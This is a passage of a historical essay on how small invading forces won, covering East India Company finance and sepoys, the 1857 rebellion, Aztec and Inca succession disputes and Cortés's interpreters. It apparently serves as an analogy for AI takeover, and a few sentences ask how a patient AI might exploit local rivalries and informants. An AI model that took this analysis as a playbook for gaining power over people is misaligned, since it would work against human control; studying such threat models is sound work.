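The new infantry carried flintlock muskets, which were slow to load and inaccurate beyond a hundred yards or so. Drill made up for this by teaching the men to stand in close ranks and fire in groups, so that some were always shooting while others loaded. They had light cannon beside them, and cavalry charging the line came under fire all the way in, provided the infantry did not run.

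Both companies rented these troops out to Indian princes before either held much territory. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, any prince could hire them for cash and a promise of trading rights, and once one prince had a European contingent, his enemies wanted one too.

At first the British left many sepoys under the Indian captains who had recruited them, but in the late 1750s they began to group the men into battalions with uniforms, muskets and British officers. Clive formed the first in Bengal in 1757, a few months before Plassey. Indians still held ranks such as subedar, the head of an infantry company, and British officers consulted them about discipline. But every subedar ranked below the most junior British officer, and World History Encyclopedia notes that no sepoy could become a full officer until the twentieth century. Before the change, a captain who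 had brought several hundred followers into the Company's service could lead them out again, but hardly any Indian now commanded enough men to do that.

The army still depended on India for almost everything else. Roy (2011), in *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, argues that the Company won by combining British and Indian military institutions, and that Indian men, animals and money were crucial to this combination. Indians also carried the baggage and water, cooked the food and moved the ammunition.

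### Pay, pensions and caste

North India already had many men who fought for wages. *Mercenaries and private military corporations in ancient and early medieval South Asia* describes rulers hiring poor farmers and discharged soldiers through their clan leaders or village landlords. Such men changed employers when a better one came along, so the Company could recruit them simply by offering better terms than other employers.

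The East India Company paid its sepoys modest wages. *The Bengal army and the outbreak of the Indian mutiny* (David, 2001) gives a sepoy's pay in 1857 as seven rupees a month, and cites an estimate that food, firewood and tobacco had cost nearly half that amount in 1848. But farm labourers in Faizabad, in Awadh, earned only about four rupees a month in 1873, when a sepoy still earned seven. The Company also paid fairly regularly, whereas many Indian rulers let their soldiers' wages fall months behind.

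Alavi (1995) argues in *Tradition and Transition in Northern India 1770-1830* that the Company built a loyal, high-status army in Bengal by paying attention to kinship, diet and caste, and that this mattered as much as pensions and pay for disabled soldiers. The Company recruited heavily among Brahmins, the highest Hindu caste, and Rajputs, a caste of landholders and soldiers, and it accommodated their rules about food. Men could serve beside relatives and neighbours without losing their standing at home.

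Peers's *Between Mars and Mammon* reprints regimental records of 2,428 recruits to the 35th Bengal Native Infantry in the 1820s. About two thirds were Brahmins or Rajputs, and some 60 percent came from Awadh. The Company had beaten Awadh's nawab at Buxar, but Awadh was still a separate state.

Bengal officers also flogged their men less than officers in Madras and Bombay, the Company's other two headquarters, or presidencies, which had their own armies. In 1831 a general noted in his diary that an average infantry regiment had 3.4 floggings in Bengal, 18.5 in Madras and 29.1 in Bombay.

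### Buxar and the taxes of Bengal

An army must be paid every month, but a land tax comes in after the harvest. A ruler who wanted a standing army therefore needed both tax revenue and someone willing to lend against it. The Company got both in Bengal within a few years of the Battle of Plassey.

Mir Qasim, whom the Company made nawab in 1760, assigned it the revenues of several districts in return for troops to defend his state. He then disputed the Company's claim that its trade inside Bengal was exempt from tolls. Weapons and Warfare reports that in July 1763 the British sent those troops to arrest him. The attempt failed and he captured several hundred of them, but he lost the war that followed and fled to Awadh.

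Mir Qasim had seen what drilled infantry could do, so he set up workshops to make muskets and hired European adventurers to train his men. Some of these troops fought at Buxar on October 22, 1764, but by then Awadh was paying them. Mir Qasim had run out of money. He had promised to pay Awadh's army but could not, and Awadh's ruler took what remained of his treasure.

The Company had pay problems too. Its soldiers had mutinied more than once that year, and its commander, Hector Munro, had executed about two dozen sepoys by tying them to the mouths of cannons and firing. At Buxar he had 857 Europeans, 5,297 sepoys and 918 Indian cavalry. They held off repeated cavalry attacks, then advanced and broke the opposing army. Buxar is better evidence than Plassey that the Company's army could fight, because no enemy commander at Buxar had agreed to hold back his troops.

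The victory gave the Company the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In September 1765 Clive wrote to its directors that he expected 25 million rupees in revenue over the coming year and no more than 6 million in civil and military costs. The nawab would receive 4.2 million and the emperor 2.6 million, leaving a surplus of 12.2 million, or about £1.65 million. Bengal's farmers would pay for the army that ruled them, and the directors could use the surplus to buy goods for export.

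This was far too hopeful. Military costs rose, a famine killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769 and 1770, and by 1772 the Company had to ask the British government for a loan. But the Company's tax income was still larger and steadier than most of its rivals', and Indian bankers would lend against it.

Under the nawabs, the greatest of these bankers were the Jagat Seths, who handled much of Bengal's revenue and helped plan the overthrow of Siraj ud-Daula. Mir Qasim had the heads of the family killed in 1763, but other houses, particularly in Benares, took over much of their business. Besides lending money, a banker could sell the Company a *hundi*, a bill that his agent in a distant city would pay in silver. An army near that city could then collect its wages without waiting for carts of coin from Calcutta, and the Company repaid the banker from its taxes.

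The Company borrowed against the land tax to pay soldiers, who conquered districts that yielded more land tax. Allied rulers also paid for Company troops stationed in their states. When they fell behind, the Company could take land instead, as in 1801, when Awadh gave up about half its territory.

The loop was not always profitable. Peers argues that officers and officials in India put the army's needs first in peace as well as war, often against the wishes of directors who wanted to save money. Lord Amherst arrived as governor-general intending to cut spending, but the British community in Calcutta pushed him into a war with Burma (1824–26) that looked neither vital nor profitable. By then the army was one of the main reasons the Company needed more revenue.

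### The size of the army

The army grew enormously, but its European share changed little after the 1760s. The figures for 1834–35 come from Peers, and those for 1857 from *East India Company armies on the eve of the Indian rebellion* (2013).

| Date | Force counted | Europeans | Indians | European share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1757 | Clive's army at Plassey | About 750 | About 2,100 sepoys | 26% |
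| 1764 | Munro's army at Buxar | 857 | 6,215 | 12% |
| 1767 | Company troops on the south-east coast | 2,502 | 15,490 | 14% |
| 1834–35 | Bengal Army | About 15,000 | About 100,000 | 13% |
| 1857 | Regular armies of all three presidencies | 39,500 | 231,751 | 15% |
| 1857 | The same, with local forces and military police | 39,500 | 311,038 | 11% |

The rows cover different forces, so they show the growth only roughly. NIOS, India's national open school, puts the combined strength of the three armies at about 200,000 in 1824. Figures for the number of Europeans in 1857 vary slightly, and David gives 43,000. The shares are close to the average of seven Indians to one Briton given in World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*.

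Europeans made up a much larger share of this army than of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, which was about 1 percent Spanish. The Company also controlled its sepoys, who were auxiliaries, far more than Cortés controlled his Tlaxcalan allies.

Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military advantage in Asia before the nineteenth century, and the Company's conquests fit that argument better than they first seem to. The officers and much of the drill were European, but roughly six in seven soldiers were Indian, and most of the money came from India.

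### Drill, credit or wages

According to Peers, the British had no clear advantage in weapons until the middle of the nineteenth century, and by then they had already made most of their major conquests. Historians once credited the Company's victories to British discipline and firepower, or to British character. Peers thinks other studies have largely refuted the technological explanations, and he dismisses the ones based on character as racist.

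Drill did matter in the 1740s, when it was new to India, but Indian rulers soon adopted it. They hired French, British and other European officers, cast modern cannon and raised sepoy battalions. In the south, Mysore fired iron-cased rockets at the Company's troops, and in 1780 it destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000. The Marathas fought the British to a settlement in 1782. Roy notes that the artillery of Sindia, one of the leading Maratha rulers, followed the Gribeauval system, the French army's standard.

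The war of 1803 between the Company and the Marathas is therefore a fairly good test of the technological explanation. At Assaye, Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, beat Sindia's guns and drilled infantry, but about 1,600 men of his small army were killed or wounded. His sepoys and British regulars were very good at attacking under fire, so discipline still gave him some advantage.

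According to Goodreads' summary, Randolf Cooper's history of that war, *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, argues that the real contest was for control of South Asia's military economy, and that victory depended more on economics and intelligence than on drill and technology. Sindia's officers served for pay, so the Company could draw them away. It offered to provide for British officers who left his service, and many did. Perron, the Frenchman who commanded Sindia's forces in the north, surrendered to the British a few weeks into the war.

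William Dalrymple comes to a similar view in *The Anarchy* (2019), but emphasises credit. He argues that the Company prevailed because it could raise and move more money than any Indian state, with the help of Indian financiers who trusted it to repay them.

Credit and the ability to outbid rivals are hard to separate, since the Company needed credit to outbid anyone. Besides the size of the wage, sepoys cared whether it would arrive and whether there would be a pension. A ruler who could match the Company's pay for one campaign, but not for twenty years, was offering much less. On that reading, the Company's main advantage was that people trusted its promises to pay, which it could keep because it had Bengal's taxes.

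The explanation works less well for the early years, because the Company won at Buxar before it had those taxes, with soldiers who had recently mutinied. Drill and good command probably mattered most there, and money mattered more in the later wars against rivals who also had drilled troops.

### The rebellion of 1857

In 1844 the governor-general, Henry Hardinge, wrote that "our power rests exclusively on the fidelity of this native army". In 1857 most of the Bengal Army rebelled.

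The immediate cause was a new rifle, whose greased paper cartridges soldiers had to bite open. According to StrategyPage, a rumour spread that the grease was beef fat, which offended Hindus, or pork fat, which offended Muslims. On May 10, 1857 the sepoys at Meerut mutinied and set off for Delhi, about forty miles away. David's list of garrisons shows three Indian infantry regiments and a company of Indian gunners at Delhi, and no European unit. The city fell on May 11, and the rebels proclaimed the aged Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, as their ruler.

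David estimates that 40,412 regular soldiers of the Bengal Army had mutinied by the end of the year. The British disarmed or disbanded another 26,681 to keep them from joining the mutiny. Only 6,065 stayed loyal, about 8 percent of the men he counts, though he leaves out many who were on leave when the rebellion began.

Most historians since 1900 have emphasised religion or wider discontent in north Indian society. David thinks the sepoys' main complaints were about their work: low pay, slow promotion and worsening relations with their officers. In his view the plotters hoped for better careers under a restored Indian ruler, and used the cartridges to win over men who were already unhappy. He also thinks slack discipline had made the sepoys overconfident. Three days before the Meerut mutiny, a newspaper described them as "confident of their power to dictate terms to their masters".

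His evidence shows that the rebels cared about pay, but it does not rule out sincere fear for their religion, and he concedes that many may have convinced themselves it was in danger. Low pay alone is also a poor explanation, since sepoys had long served for the same seven rupees.

The armies of Madras and Bombay stayed almost entirely loyal in 1857. They recruited more widely than the Bengal Army, whose high-caste soldiers came from one region and often from the same families, which gave them what *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia article, calls a sense of fraternity. But region doesn't fully explain the difference. By Peers's figures, a third of the Bombay Army also came from Hindustan, the plain of the upper Ganges, in about 1828. If that was still roughly true in 1857, the Bengal Army's own habits and grievances must have mattered a good deal.

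The rebellion also helps to separate the effects of drill from those of money, because the rebels kept the Company's drill. The band at Faizabad still played at mess every night. Indian officers in Delhi court-martialed a sentry who had fallen asleep. A British magistrate who watched rebels besiege a town early in 1858 described bugle calls, stretchers for the wounded and a well-stocked market.

The rebels did not have the Company's income. A proclamation at Delhi promised sepoys ten rupees a month, three more than the British paid. But Bahadur Shah had no treasury, and he told his son that he could not collect the land tax until the country was at peace. He also told his son to turn away volunteers from outside the Company's old regiments unless they could support themselves for two months. By early September his soldiers wanted 573,000 rupees a month and were threatening to plunder the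 city, and on September 2 each infantryman got one rupee.

This supports the view that steady revenue was the Company's great strength, but the two sides differed in other ways too. The rebels lacked experienced senior commanders, since the Company had never let an Indian lead more than a small unit. Their commander-in-chief at Delhi, Bakht Khan, had been a subedar of artillery. The British also had the new rifles, the telegraph and reinforcements on the way by sea.

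### How the British replaced the Bengal Army

The British retook Delhi in September 1857, before most of the troops from Britain had arrived, with an army that was mostly not British. It included Sikhs and other Punjabis, whose kingdom the Company had annexed only eight years earlier, and Gurkhas from the hills of Nepal. The Bengal sepoys had helped to conquer the Punjab, so Sikhs had little reason to side with them. Nepal, an independent state, also joined the British as an ally. Its ruler, Jang Bahadur, led an army that helped retake Lucknow, the capital of Awadh, and Nepal got back land it had lost to the Company in 1816.

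By 1859 there were 98,000 European soldiers in India, more than double the number before the rebellion. They did much of the later fighting, but the British could hardly have held on until all of them arrived without help from the Punjabis and calm in Madras and Bombay.

The British depended on Indian soldiers, as Hardinge said, but they depended less on the Bengal Army than he thought. When one group of auxiliaries turned on them, they found others, some of whom disliked the rebels more than they disliked the British. Cortés had a similar choice of allies among the Mexica's neighbours. A general refusal to serve would have been much more dangerous to the British than the Bengal Army's revolt, large as it was.

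The British set out to prevent any single group from threatening them like that again. In 1858 the Crown took over the Company's government and armies. In 1859 a royal commission on reorganising the troops, led by Jonathan Peel, the war secretary, recommended keeping about 80,000 Europeans in India, with at most two Indian soldiers to each European in the Bengal infantry and cavalry and three in Madras and Bombay. Bengal had more than six to each European before the rebellion. David puts the actual ratio at about two to one until 1914, so Europeans went from roughly a seventh of the army to a third.

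Europeans also took over nearly all the artillery, and the British stationed one European regiment with every two Indian ones so that every major garrison had some European troops. Indian soldiers remained in the majority because European soldiers were expensive and there were never enough of them.

Recruiters moved from Awadh to the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier. By 1893 only nine of the Bengal Army's 64 infantry regiments consisted of high-caste men. Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, wanted each regiment to differ from the next. If one mutinied, he wrote, the next should be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it".

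Officials disagreed over how to arrange this. Some regiments mixed men from many groups, but their commanders began to report that after years together the men no longer felt very different from one another. The government saw this as a danger and abolished the mixed regiments in Bengal in 1883, after which each group had its own company or regiment.

The British also promoted Indian officers on merit more often, gave them companies to command and raised their pay, though a sepoy's basic pay stayed at seven rupees until 1895. David counts twenty mutinies between 1858 and 1947, none before 1886. Those before the Second World War were mostly small protests over pay, promotion and conditions.

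## Divided empires and succession crises

Divisions like those that helped the British in 1857 also existed at the start of all three conquests. Each of the conquered states had bitter enemies nearby, a recent fight over its throne, or both. Small forces might never have conquered anything large without such divisions. But if nearly every state had them, they explain much less.

### Discontent in the Aztec Empire

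Indirect rule let the Mexica run the Aztec Empire with few resources, but subject kings could easily break away. They kept their own courts, land and soldiers, and stayed loyal mostly because they feared that a Mexica army would punish them if they stopped paying tribute. Cortés told Charles V that after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan in 1520, the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, offered his subjects a year free of tribute if they made war on the Spaniards and their allies. If that is true, the Mexica knew that their subjects resented paying tribute.

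Only some of Cortés's allies were resentful subjects of the Aztec empire. Tlaxcala was an enemy outside the empire, and Texcoco, which helped rule it, was divided over who should take its own throne.

Nezahualpilli, who had ruled Texcoco for more than 45 years, died in 1515 without naming an heir. The nobles chose his son Cacama, reportedly under pressure from Moctezuma, who wanted more control over the city. Another son, Ixtlilxochitl, would not accept a king he regarded as Moctezuma's man. He raised an army, and the brothers divided the kingdom, with Ixtlilxochitl holding the northern towns. So when Cortés arrived in 1519, a prince with his own soldiers already wanted to weaken Tenochtitlan. Lesbre (2020) describes Ixtlilxochitl bringing thousands of warriors to the siege, at first on behalf of another brother whom Cortés had put on the throne.

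The succession rules of central Mexican dynasties made disputes like this likely. According to *Factional divisions within the Aztec (Colhua) royal family* (2009), the royal family of Tenochtitlan was polygynous and chose its kings by election. A king could leave many sons by different mothers, and each mother's relatives had something to gain from her son's election. Yet Tenochtitlan itself had chosen its kings this way for ninety years without a civil war.

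### The war between Huáscar and Atahualpa

The Incas also had no fixed rule for choosing an heir, and their dispute was much more destructive. After Huayna Capac and his chosen successor died, Huáscar took power in Cuzco, and his half-brother Atahualpa stayed in the north with much of their father's army. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Incas* says Huáscar claimed the throne by birth, while Atahualpa was his father's favourite and an experienced commander.

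Huáscar also alienated nobles in Cuzco by threatening to take the estates of dead emperors. By custom a dead emperor kept his estates, and his descendants managed and lived on them.

Most accounts date the open war from about 1529 to 1532. World History Encyclopedia puts its length at six years, perhaps counting from soon after the emperor's death. The Spanish chronicler Juan de Betanzos describes battles with 60,000 men on each side. His wife was an Inca noblewoman who had been married to Atahualpa, so he heard Atahualpa's side, and his numbers may be no more reliable than those for the siege of Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar, occupied Cuzco and killed many of his relatives.

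Kuhl (2022), in *Huáscar and Atahualpa Share Inca Rule*, concludes that the war decimated the Inca elite and left the empire leaderless. "Leaderless" is an exaggeration, since Atahualpa had won and had tens of thousands of veterans. But when Pizarro found him at Cajamarca, his best generals were hundreds of miles away in Cuzco, occupying a capital whose people hated them.

The University of Minnesota's *The Inca empire in 1531* says Pizarro exploited the dissension. This explains what happened after Cajamarca better than it explains the ambush itself, which the Spaniards carried out with no local help. After Atahualpa's death, many of Huáscar's surviving supporters in Cuzco treated the Spaniards as having avenged them.

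Pizarro's timing was lucky. He had visited Tumbes, an Inca port, in 1528 and found it prosperous, but he had only a handful of men and went back to Spain for a royal licence. When he returned four years later, the town was in ruins. Nobody knows how he would have done with his 168 men in 1528.

### India after 1707

The breakup of the Mughal Empire, rather than a single civil war, opened India to conquest by the East India Company. The states that replaced the empire competed for its revenue for half a century before the Company conquered anything large. Tirthankar Roy's *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010) divides these states into two kinds. In rich provinces such as Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad, the emperor's governors took over. Elsewhere, military commanders made themselves rulers, as the Marathas did in the west and Haidar Ali did in Mysore.

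The commanders mostly came from poorer land, so they sent armies to the rich provinces to demand money. A governor usually found it cheaper to pay one of them for protection against the others than to fight them all. Tirthankar Roy calls this "a market for protection". In 1761 an alliance of Afghans, Awadh and the Rohillas, an Afghan people settled in north India, badly defeated the Marathas at Panipat, north of Delhi. Four years later the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and joined the market for protection as another protector.

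There were also rival claimants within the states, and several of the Company's wars began when one of them looked for a European backer:

- **Carnatic.** In 1749 Chanda Sahib, with French help, killed the nawab in battle and claimed his title. The British backed the nawab's son, Muhammad Ali, who eventually won.
- **Bengal.** Siraj ud-Daula succeeded his grandfather in 1756, and an aunt and a cousin both opposed him. The grandfather had himself taken the province in 1740 by killing the previous nawab.
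- **Maratha state.** The peshwa, or chief minister, was its real ruler. After the murder of a young peshwa in 1773, his uncle Raghunath Rao asked the Company to help him take the office, which led to war in 1775. In 1802 another peshwa, Baji Rao II, fled from a rival Maratha army and signed away much of his independence for British protection. The war of 1803 followed.

Competition between the states also weakened them. Tirthankar Roy estimates that the states of India had a combined revenue of about £38 million around 1707. By 1800 the Indian states had £14 million to £21 million, and British India had £8 million. The figures are rough, but he thinks conquest alone does not account for the fall in revenue. Rulers who needed soldiers paid commanders with land and tax rights, which left the rulers less money for the next war.

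But he doubts that quarrelsome leaders are a general explanation, because Mysore under Tipu Sultan, Haidar Ali's son, lost despite its undivided leadership. He says the same of Hyderabad under its first Nizam, although it had its own succession war when the Nizam died in 1748.

He also rejects the idea that Europeans were better at treacherous deals, since the ancient Indian manuals on statecraft all recommend intrigue. Several Indian rulers played the Europeans off against one another, though Kokotajlo wondered why no local ruler had done so. Hyderabad's rulers, for example, employed French officers for decades while dealing with the British.

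### Three states and one invader

A review of Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, makes the related point that no Indian power had the money and troops to drive the British out alone. Several of them together probably could have, and a small example with invented numbers helps explain why they seldom tried.

Suppose three states face an invader, and each values its independence at 100. A state loses 40 by joining the war. Each state that joins adds 30 percentage points to the chance of driving the invader out, so all three together have a 90 percent chance. If the invader is driven out, all three states stay independent, including any that did not fight. Otherwise, the invader eventually takes all three. The table gives a state's expected gain.

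| Other states that fight | If it fights | If it stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50 | 60 |
| One | 20 | 30 |
| None | −10 | 0 |

Staying at home is better in every row, because fighting takes away 40 and adds only 30. If all three rulers see this, nobody fights and each ends up with nothing, although each would have had 50 if all three had fought.

A ruler can also hire the invader. Suppose he pays it 20 for its help and takes land worth 50 from a neighbour. He now has 150, but he keeps it only if the invader doesn't turn on him later. If the chance that he keeps it is p, his expected payoff is 150p − 20. This is more than the 50 he would get from the full alliance if p is above 47 percent, and more than the 60 he would get by letting the other two fight if p is above 53 percent. So hiring the invader can be reasonable if he thinks it is slightly more likely than not to keep its word.

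His neighbours might also break their word. Suppose he thinks there is a one in three chance that his partners would attack him after a joint victory and take everything. The alliance is worth only 20, so hiring the invader is better if p is above 27 percent. An invader that is not very trustworthy can therefore still find clients when the neighbours are also unreliable.

The example leaves out that states expecting to deal with each other for decades can punish a neighbour that stays out of a war, which makes cooperation easier. Indian coalitions did form, including the one that lost at Buxar. Around 1780 the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore all agreed to fight the Company, which came close to disaster in the south. Warren Hastings, the governor-general, broke up the coalition by giving a district back to Hyderabad, paying off one Maratha ruler and negotiating through another.

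By 1783, when Bussy, the French commander in India, wanted to unite the same three powers against the English, the chance had gone. According to Gandhi's *Modern South India*, the three had no interest in allying with one another, and Bussy noted that the Marathas and the Nizam had made an alliance of their own.

### Oak and Swamy on why Indian rulers joined the Company

In *Commitment and Conquest*, the economists Mandar Oak and Anand Swamy (2009) argue that Indian rulers allied with the Company because they could trust its promises more than each other's. Historians have usually blamed short-sightedness for these alliances. Oak and Swamy note that military strength both helped and hurt the Company, because a strong newcomer gives everyone else a reason to unite against it. In their account, the rulers' greater trust in the Company kept them from uniting. Oak and Swamy (2010) were more cautious.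 They accepted that military strength and mutual distrust were both part of the explanation, and called the Company's credibility imperfect but essential.

The Company had a commitment problem. It could promise not to attack an ally, but once it had beaten the ally's neighbour, it might have no reason to keep that promise. *Myopia or strategic behavior?* (Oak and Swamy 2012) argues that Pitt's India Act of 1784, which restricted unprovoked wars by the Company, changed the Company's behaviour and so made its promises easier to believe.

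Their test is the Third Mysore War. In 1787 the Marathas offered the new governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, a defensive alliance against Tipu. He wanted to accept but declined because the act did not allow it unless Tipu moved first. He also turned down a similar request from Hyderabad. At the end of 1789 Tipu attacked Travancore, a southern state allied to the Company, which freed Cornwallis to fight. The Marathas and Hyderabad joined him in 1790. Two years later Tipu had to give up half his territory, which the three allies shared. In the terms of the example, the two rulers had hired the invader against a neighbour and received what it promised them.

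The theory also fits how the allies treated each other. In 1795 the Marathas attacked Hyderabad, their ally three years earlier, and defeated it at Kharda. The Company had not attacked either of them since the war, but it refused to help Hyderabad.

But the Company was less restrained than the theory requires. *History of Tipu Sultan* reports that Cornwallis tried to form a coalition of the Marathas, Hyderabad and the English in October 1787, two years before Tipu attacked Travancore. The restraint also did not last, and in 1799 a new governor-general, Lord Wellesley, attacked Mysore again. Collins's *Imperial expansionism* describes how the British killed Tipu and installed a puppet ruler. Wellesley had already forced Hyderabad to dismiss its French-trained troops, and in 1803 the Company was at war with the Marathas.

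So the allies were right about the Company for roughly a decade and then wrong. Allying with it may still have been reasonable in 1790, when Tipu was a more immediate danger than anything the British might do later. The act of 1784 can't explain earlier alliances, though. Magzter's *Anglo-Mysore Wars* describes the Nizam joining the British against Haidar Ali in 1766 and then changing sides during the war. A ruler who feared his neighbour enough would ally with the Company without much trust in it, but he would also abandon it sooner.

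### Why the Maya held out longer than the Mexica

Division did not always make conquest easy, since some of the most divided peoples held out longest. When the Spaniards came, the Maya of Yucatán lived in more than a dozen small states that often fought one another. But the Spaniards took about twenty years to control the north of the peninsula, and the last independent Maya kingdom, in the forests of Guatemala, fell in 1697. The University of Groningen's *Spain's Territorial Conquest in the Americas* quotes a historian who thought more Spaniards died in the conquest of Yucatán than in the Aztec and Inca conquests combined. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no king, stayed independent into the nineteenth century.

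Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* calls it ironic that the well-organised empires were more vulnerable to wholesale takeover than fragmented peoples like the Maya. The usual explanation is that a conqueror could take over a centralised state's existing systems for collecting tribute and labour. Hundreds of towns were used to sending tribute to Tenochtitlan, and local lords (kurakas) across the Andes were used to supplying labour when Cuzco demanded it. Whoever held the centre could make the same demands as long as people obeyed. In Bengal, the East India Company formally took over the tax system as the emperor's diwan, or revenue administrator.

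Yucatán and southern Chile had nothing like this to capture. A lord could surrender only his own people, so the Spaniards had to defeat or persuade each group separately, and often had to do it again after a revolt. Mises Wire, the magazine of a libertarian institute, argues that a conqueror gains more from a single victory over a larger and more centralised state. The magazine is not a neutral source on the dangers of big government, but the point is sound. It also notes that many of the Incas' subjects used the civil war to reassert their autonomy.

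The vulnerable states seem to have been centralised ones with enemies who would fight them. In Mexico, Peru and Bengal, those enemies supplied the army that took the centre, and the conquerors then drew revenue from the centre. Centralisation alone did not make a state easy to beat, since an emperor who could collect tribute from millions could also raise a very large army. Mysore was centralised and united, and the East India Company needed four wars in thirty years to destroy it, with Hyderabad's army beside its own in the last two.

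The local enemies an invader recruits can also come from outside the state under attack, as Hyderabad did against Mysore and Tlaxcala did against the Aztec Empire. The invader needs an ally with an army within marching distance of the capital.

Factors other than political structure may explain the Maya and Mapuche cases. Yucatán had no gold and poor soil, so fewer Spaniards wanted to go there, and people could flee into dense forest. The Mapuche learned to fight on horseback. Highland Guatemala is a middle case. The K'iche' and Kaqchikel Maya there had larger kingdoms and were bitter rivals. Restall describes Pedro de Alvarado using them against each other in 1524, but a brutal war continued there for the rest of the decade. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of political structure from the effects of wealth and terrain.

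The conquest of Peru was still unfinished after the Spaniards took the centre of the Inca empire. They gained the Inca system of labour and tribute in the areas they held, but Manco used what was left of it to raise an army against them.

### How common were divided states?

All three conquered states had rivals and disputed thrones, but so did many states that nobody conquered. The friar Juan de Torquemada begins the chapter on Texcoco in his *Monarquía Indiana* by remarking that kingdoms without a named heir had often fallen into wars and seditions. In the Mughal Empire, Aurangzeb won the throne in the 1650s by fighting his brothers, and no European company gained a province from that war. Spain was divided too. While Cortés was losing and then besieging Tenochtitlan in 1520 and 1521, much of Castile was in open revolt against the king he was writing to.

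Division could be a precondition of small-force conquests and still be nearly useless for predicting them, if most states were divided. Suppose that four in five states of the period had a serious rival or a disputed succession, and that every state conquered by a small force had one. A divided state's odds of conquest would then be only 1.25 times the average (1 divided by 0.8), or 1.25 to 100 if the average were 1 to 100. The four-in-five figure is a guess, but any high figure gives a similar answer.

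A narrower condition would be a better predictor. The invader needs a ruler or claimant who has his own soldiers and would rather see the invader win than his local rival, and the invader must be there to help him at the time. Ixtlilxochitl met this condition in 1520, as did the Huanca lords in 1533 and Baji Rao in 1802. Such people are rarer than quarrels, so timing matters a lot. The East India Company had been trading in Bengal for a century before Mir Jafar made his deal with it, and a newcomer that can wait, as an AI might, needs less luck than Pizarro had.

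## Interpreters, informants and local intelligence

An invader can exploit a local quarrel only if someone tells him about it in a language he understands. Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors knew very little about the places they invaded is a fair description of both Cortés and Pizarro when they landed. But they soon learned a great deal about who hated whom, nearly all of it from local people.

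### Aguilar and Malintzin

Cortés spoke only Spanish. According to the Center for History and New Media, he relied on translators to deal with allies and enemies, ask for food and get directions. His first useful interpreter was Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya of Yucatán since a shipwreck about eight years earlier. Aguilar spoke Maya, so he could not interpret once the fleet reached the part of the coast where people spoke Nahuatl.

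Malintzin, whom the Spaniards called doña Marina and many Mexicans now call La Malinche, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, her mother tongue. According to Díaz, whose story Macmillan's *Doña Marina / Malintzin* retells, her family sold her to Maya slave traders to protect her stepbrother's inheritance. She was one of twenty girls the Maya of Tabasco gave the Spaniards in 1519 after losing a battle to them. In a talk reported by Nevarez, the historian Camilla Townsend said Malintzin was perhaps seventeen, and that within days the Spaniards noticed she could talk to people Aguilar could not.

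At first Cortés spoke Spanish to Aguilar, Aguilar spoke Maya to Malintzin, and she spoke Nahuatl to whomever they were meeting. The Cempoalans spoke Totonac, which none of the three knew. HistoricalMX's *Hernán Cortés's translator Malintzin* explains that Malintzin asked for someone who spoke Nahuatl because she knew the Totonacs paid tribute to Moctezuma.

Errors could build up over that many links. If each translation was right nine times in ten, which is an invented figure, about 73 percent of Cortés's sentences would have reached the lord of Cempoala correctly, and a question and its answer would both have come through correctly only about 53 percent of the time. Cortés reported to Charles V that the Cempoalans wished to become vassals of the Spanish king, a wish he had heard through this chain of interpreters.

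Malintzin soon learned Spanish, and Cortés then needed Aguilar much less. It's hard to establish how much she did beyond translating, because she left no writing and Cortés's second letter calls her only "my interpreter, who is an Indian woman". Townsend's biography, *Malintzin's Choices* (2006), pieces her life together from Spanish accounts and Nahuatl records. Wood's review of it, *Contextualizing Malinche* (2007), notes that native painters often showed her beside Cortés, gesturing with authority. The Spaniards granted her native tribute and labour and married her to one of their captains. Díaz wrote that the Spaniards would not have won the country without her.

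Townsend is more cautious. She thinks Malintzin was a slave, had no choice about whom she served, owed the Mexica nothing, and could not have stopped the Spaniards even if she had wanted to.

Her weak position probably made her a safer interpreter for Cortés. She had no lord or city of her own to serve, and she depended on him for protection. An earlier interpreter, a Maya whom the Spaniards called Melchor, had been kidnapped by a previous expedition and still had a home to return to. Díaz describes how he ran away in Tabasco and urged the people there to keep fighting.

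An AI that already reads and writes most languages would not need an interpreter, but it might still need someone like Malintzin to tell it who pays tribute to whom, if nobody has written that down.

### The warning at Cholula

Malintzin's best-known contribution is a warning that may have been false. The Spaniards reached Cholula in October 1519, and the city fed them well for two days. On the third day, according to the passage of Díaz reprinted in the American Historical Association's *Cholulans and Mexicas Plot to Defeat Spaniards*, the lords stayed away, some old men brought only water and firewood, and people stood at a distance laughing. In Díaz's account of what followed, given in Fitch (2004), *An Old Woman Warns Doña Marina of the Plot*, the wife of a local lord urged Malintzin to collect her belongings and take refuge in her house. She said Moctezuma had arranged for the Mexica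 and the townspeople to kill or capture the Spaniards that night or the next day. Malintzin told Cortés, and the massacre followed.

Only Malintzin could have confirmed this conversation, and historians have no testimony from her. Cortés also reported a plot, but he had to justify killing unarmed men. Nahuas whom Sahagún interviewed decades later blamed Tlaxcalan intrigue. The Tlaxcalan historian Muñoz Camargo blamed the Cholulans, saying they had refused to surrender and had killed a Tlaxcalan messenger. Each account favours the people who gave it. Restall, like Hassig, thinks the massacre was Tlaxcala's idea. The old woman may have told the truth, repeated a rumour or never existed, and I doubt any surviving document could show which.

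Navarrete (2019), in *Rumores, miedo y violencia en el campamento español*, points out that native allies told the Spaniards three times that the enemy was planning a surprise attack at night, first at Tlaxcala in September 1519, then at Cholula in October and again in Tenochtitlan in May 1520. The first warning was probably sound, because the Tlaxcalans did attack at night, and that gave Cortés a reason to believe the second. As the rumours spread, the Spaniards also became suspicious of the native servants and carriers they lived among.

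The third rumour ended in disaster for the Tlaxcalans, with Alvarado's massacre at the festival and then the uprising. They had gained from the killings at Cholula, but many of them died in the retreat from Tenochtitlan. If they were using rumours to steer the Spaniards, they could not control the results. Later in 1520 they influenced Cortés more openly by getting him to attack Tepeyacac.

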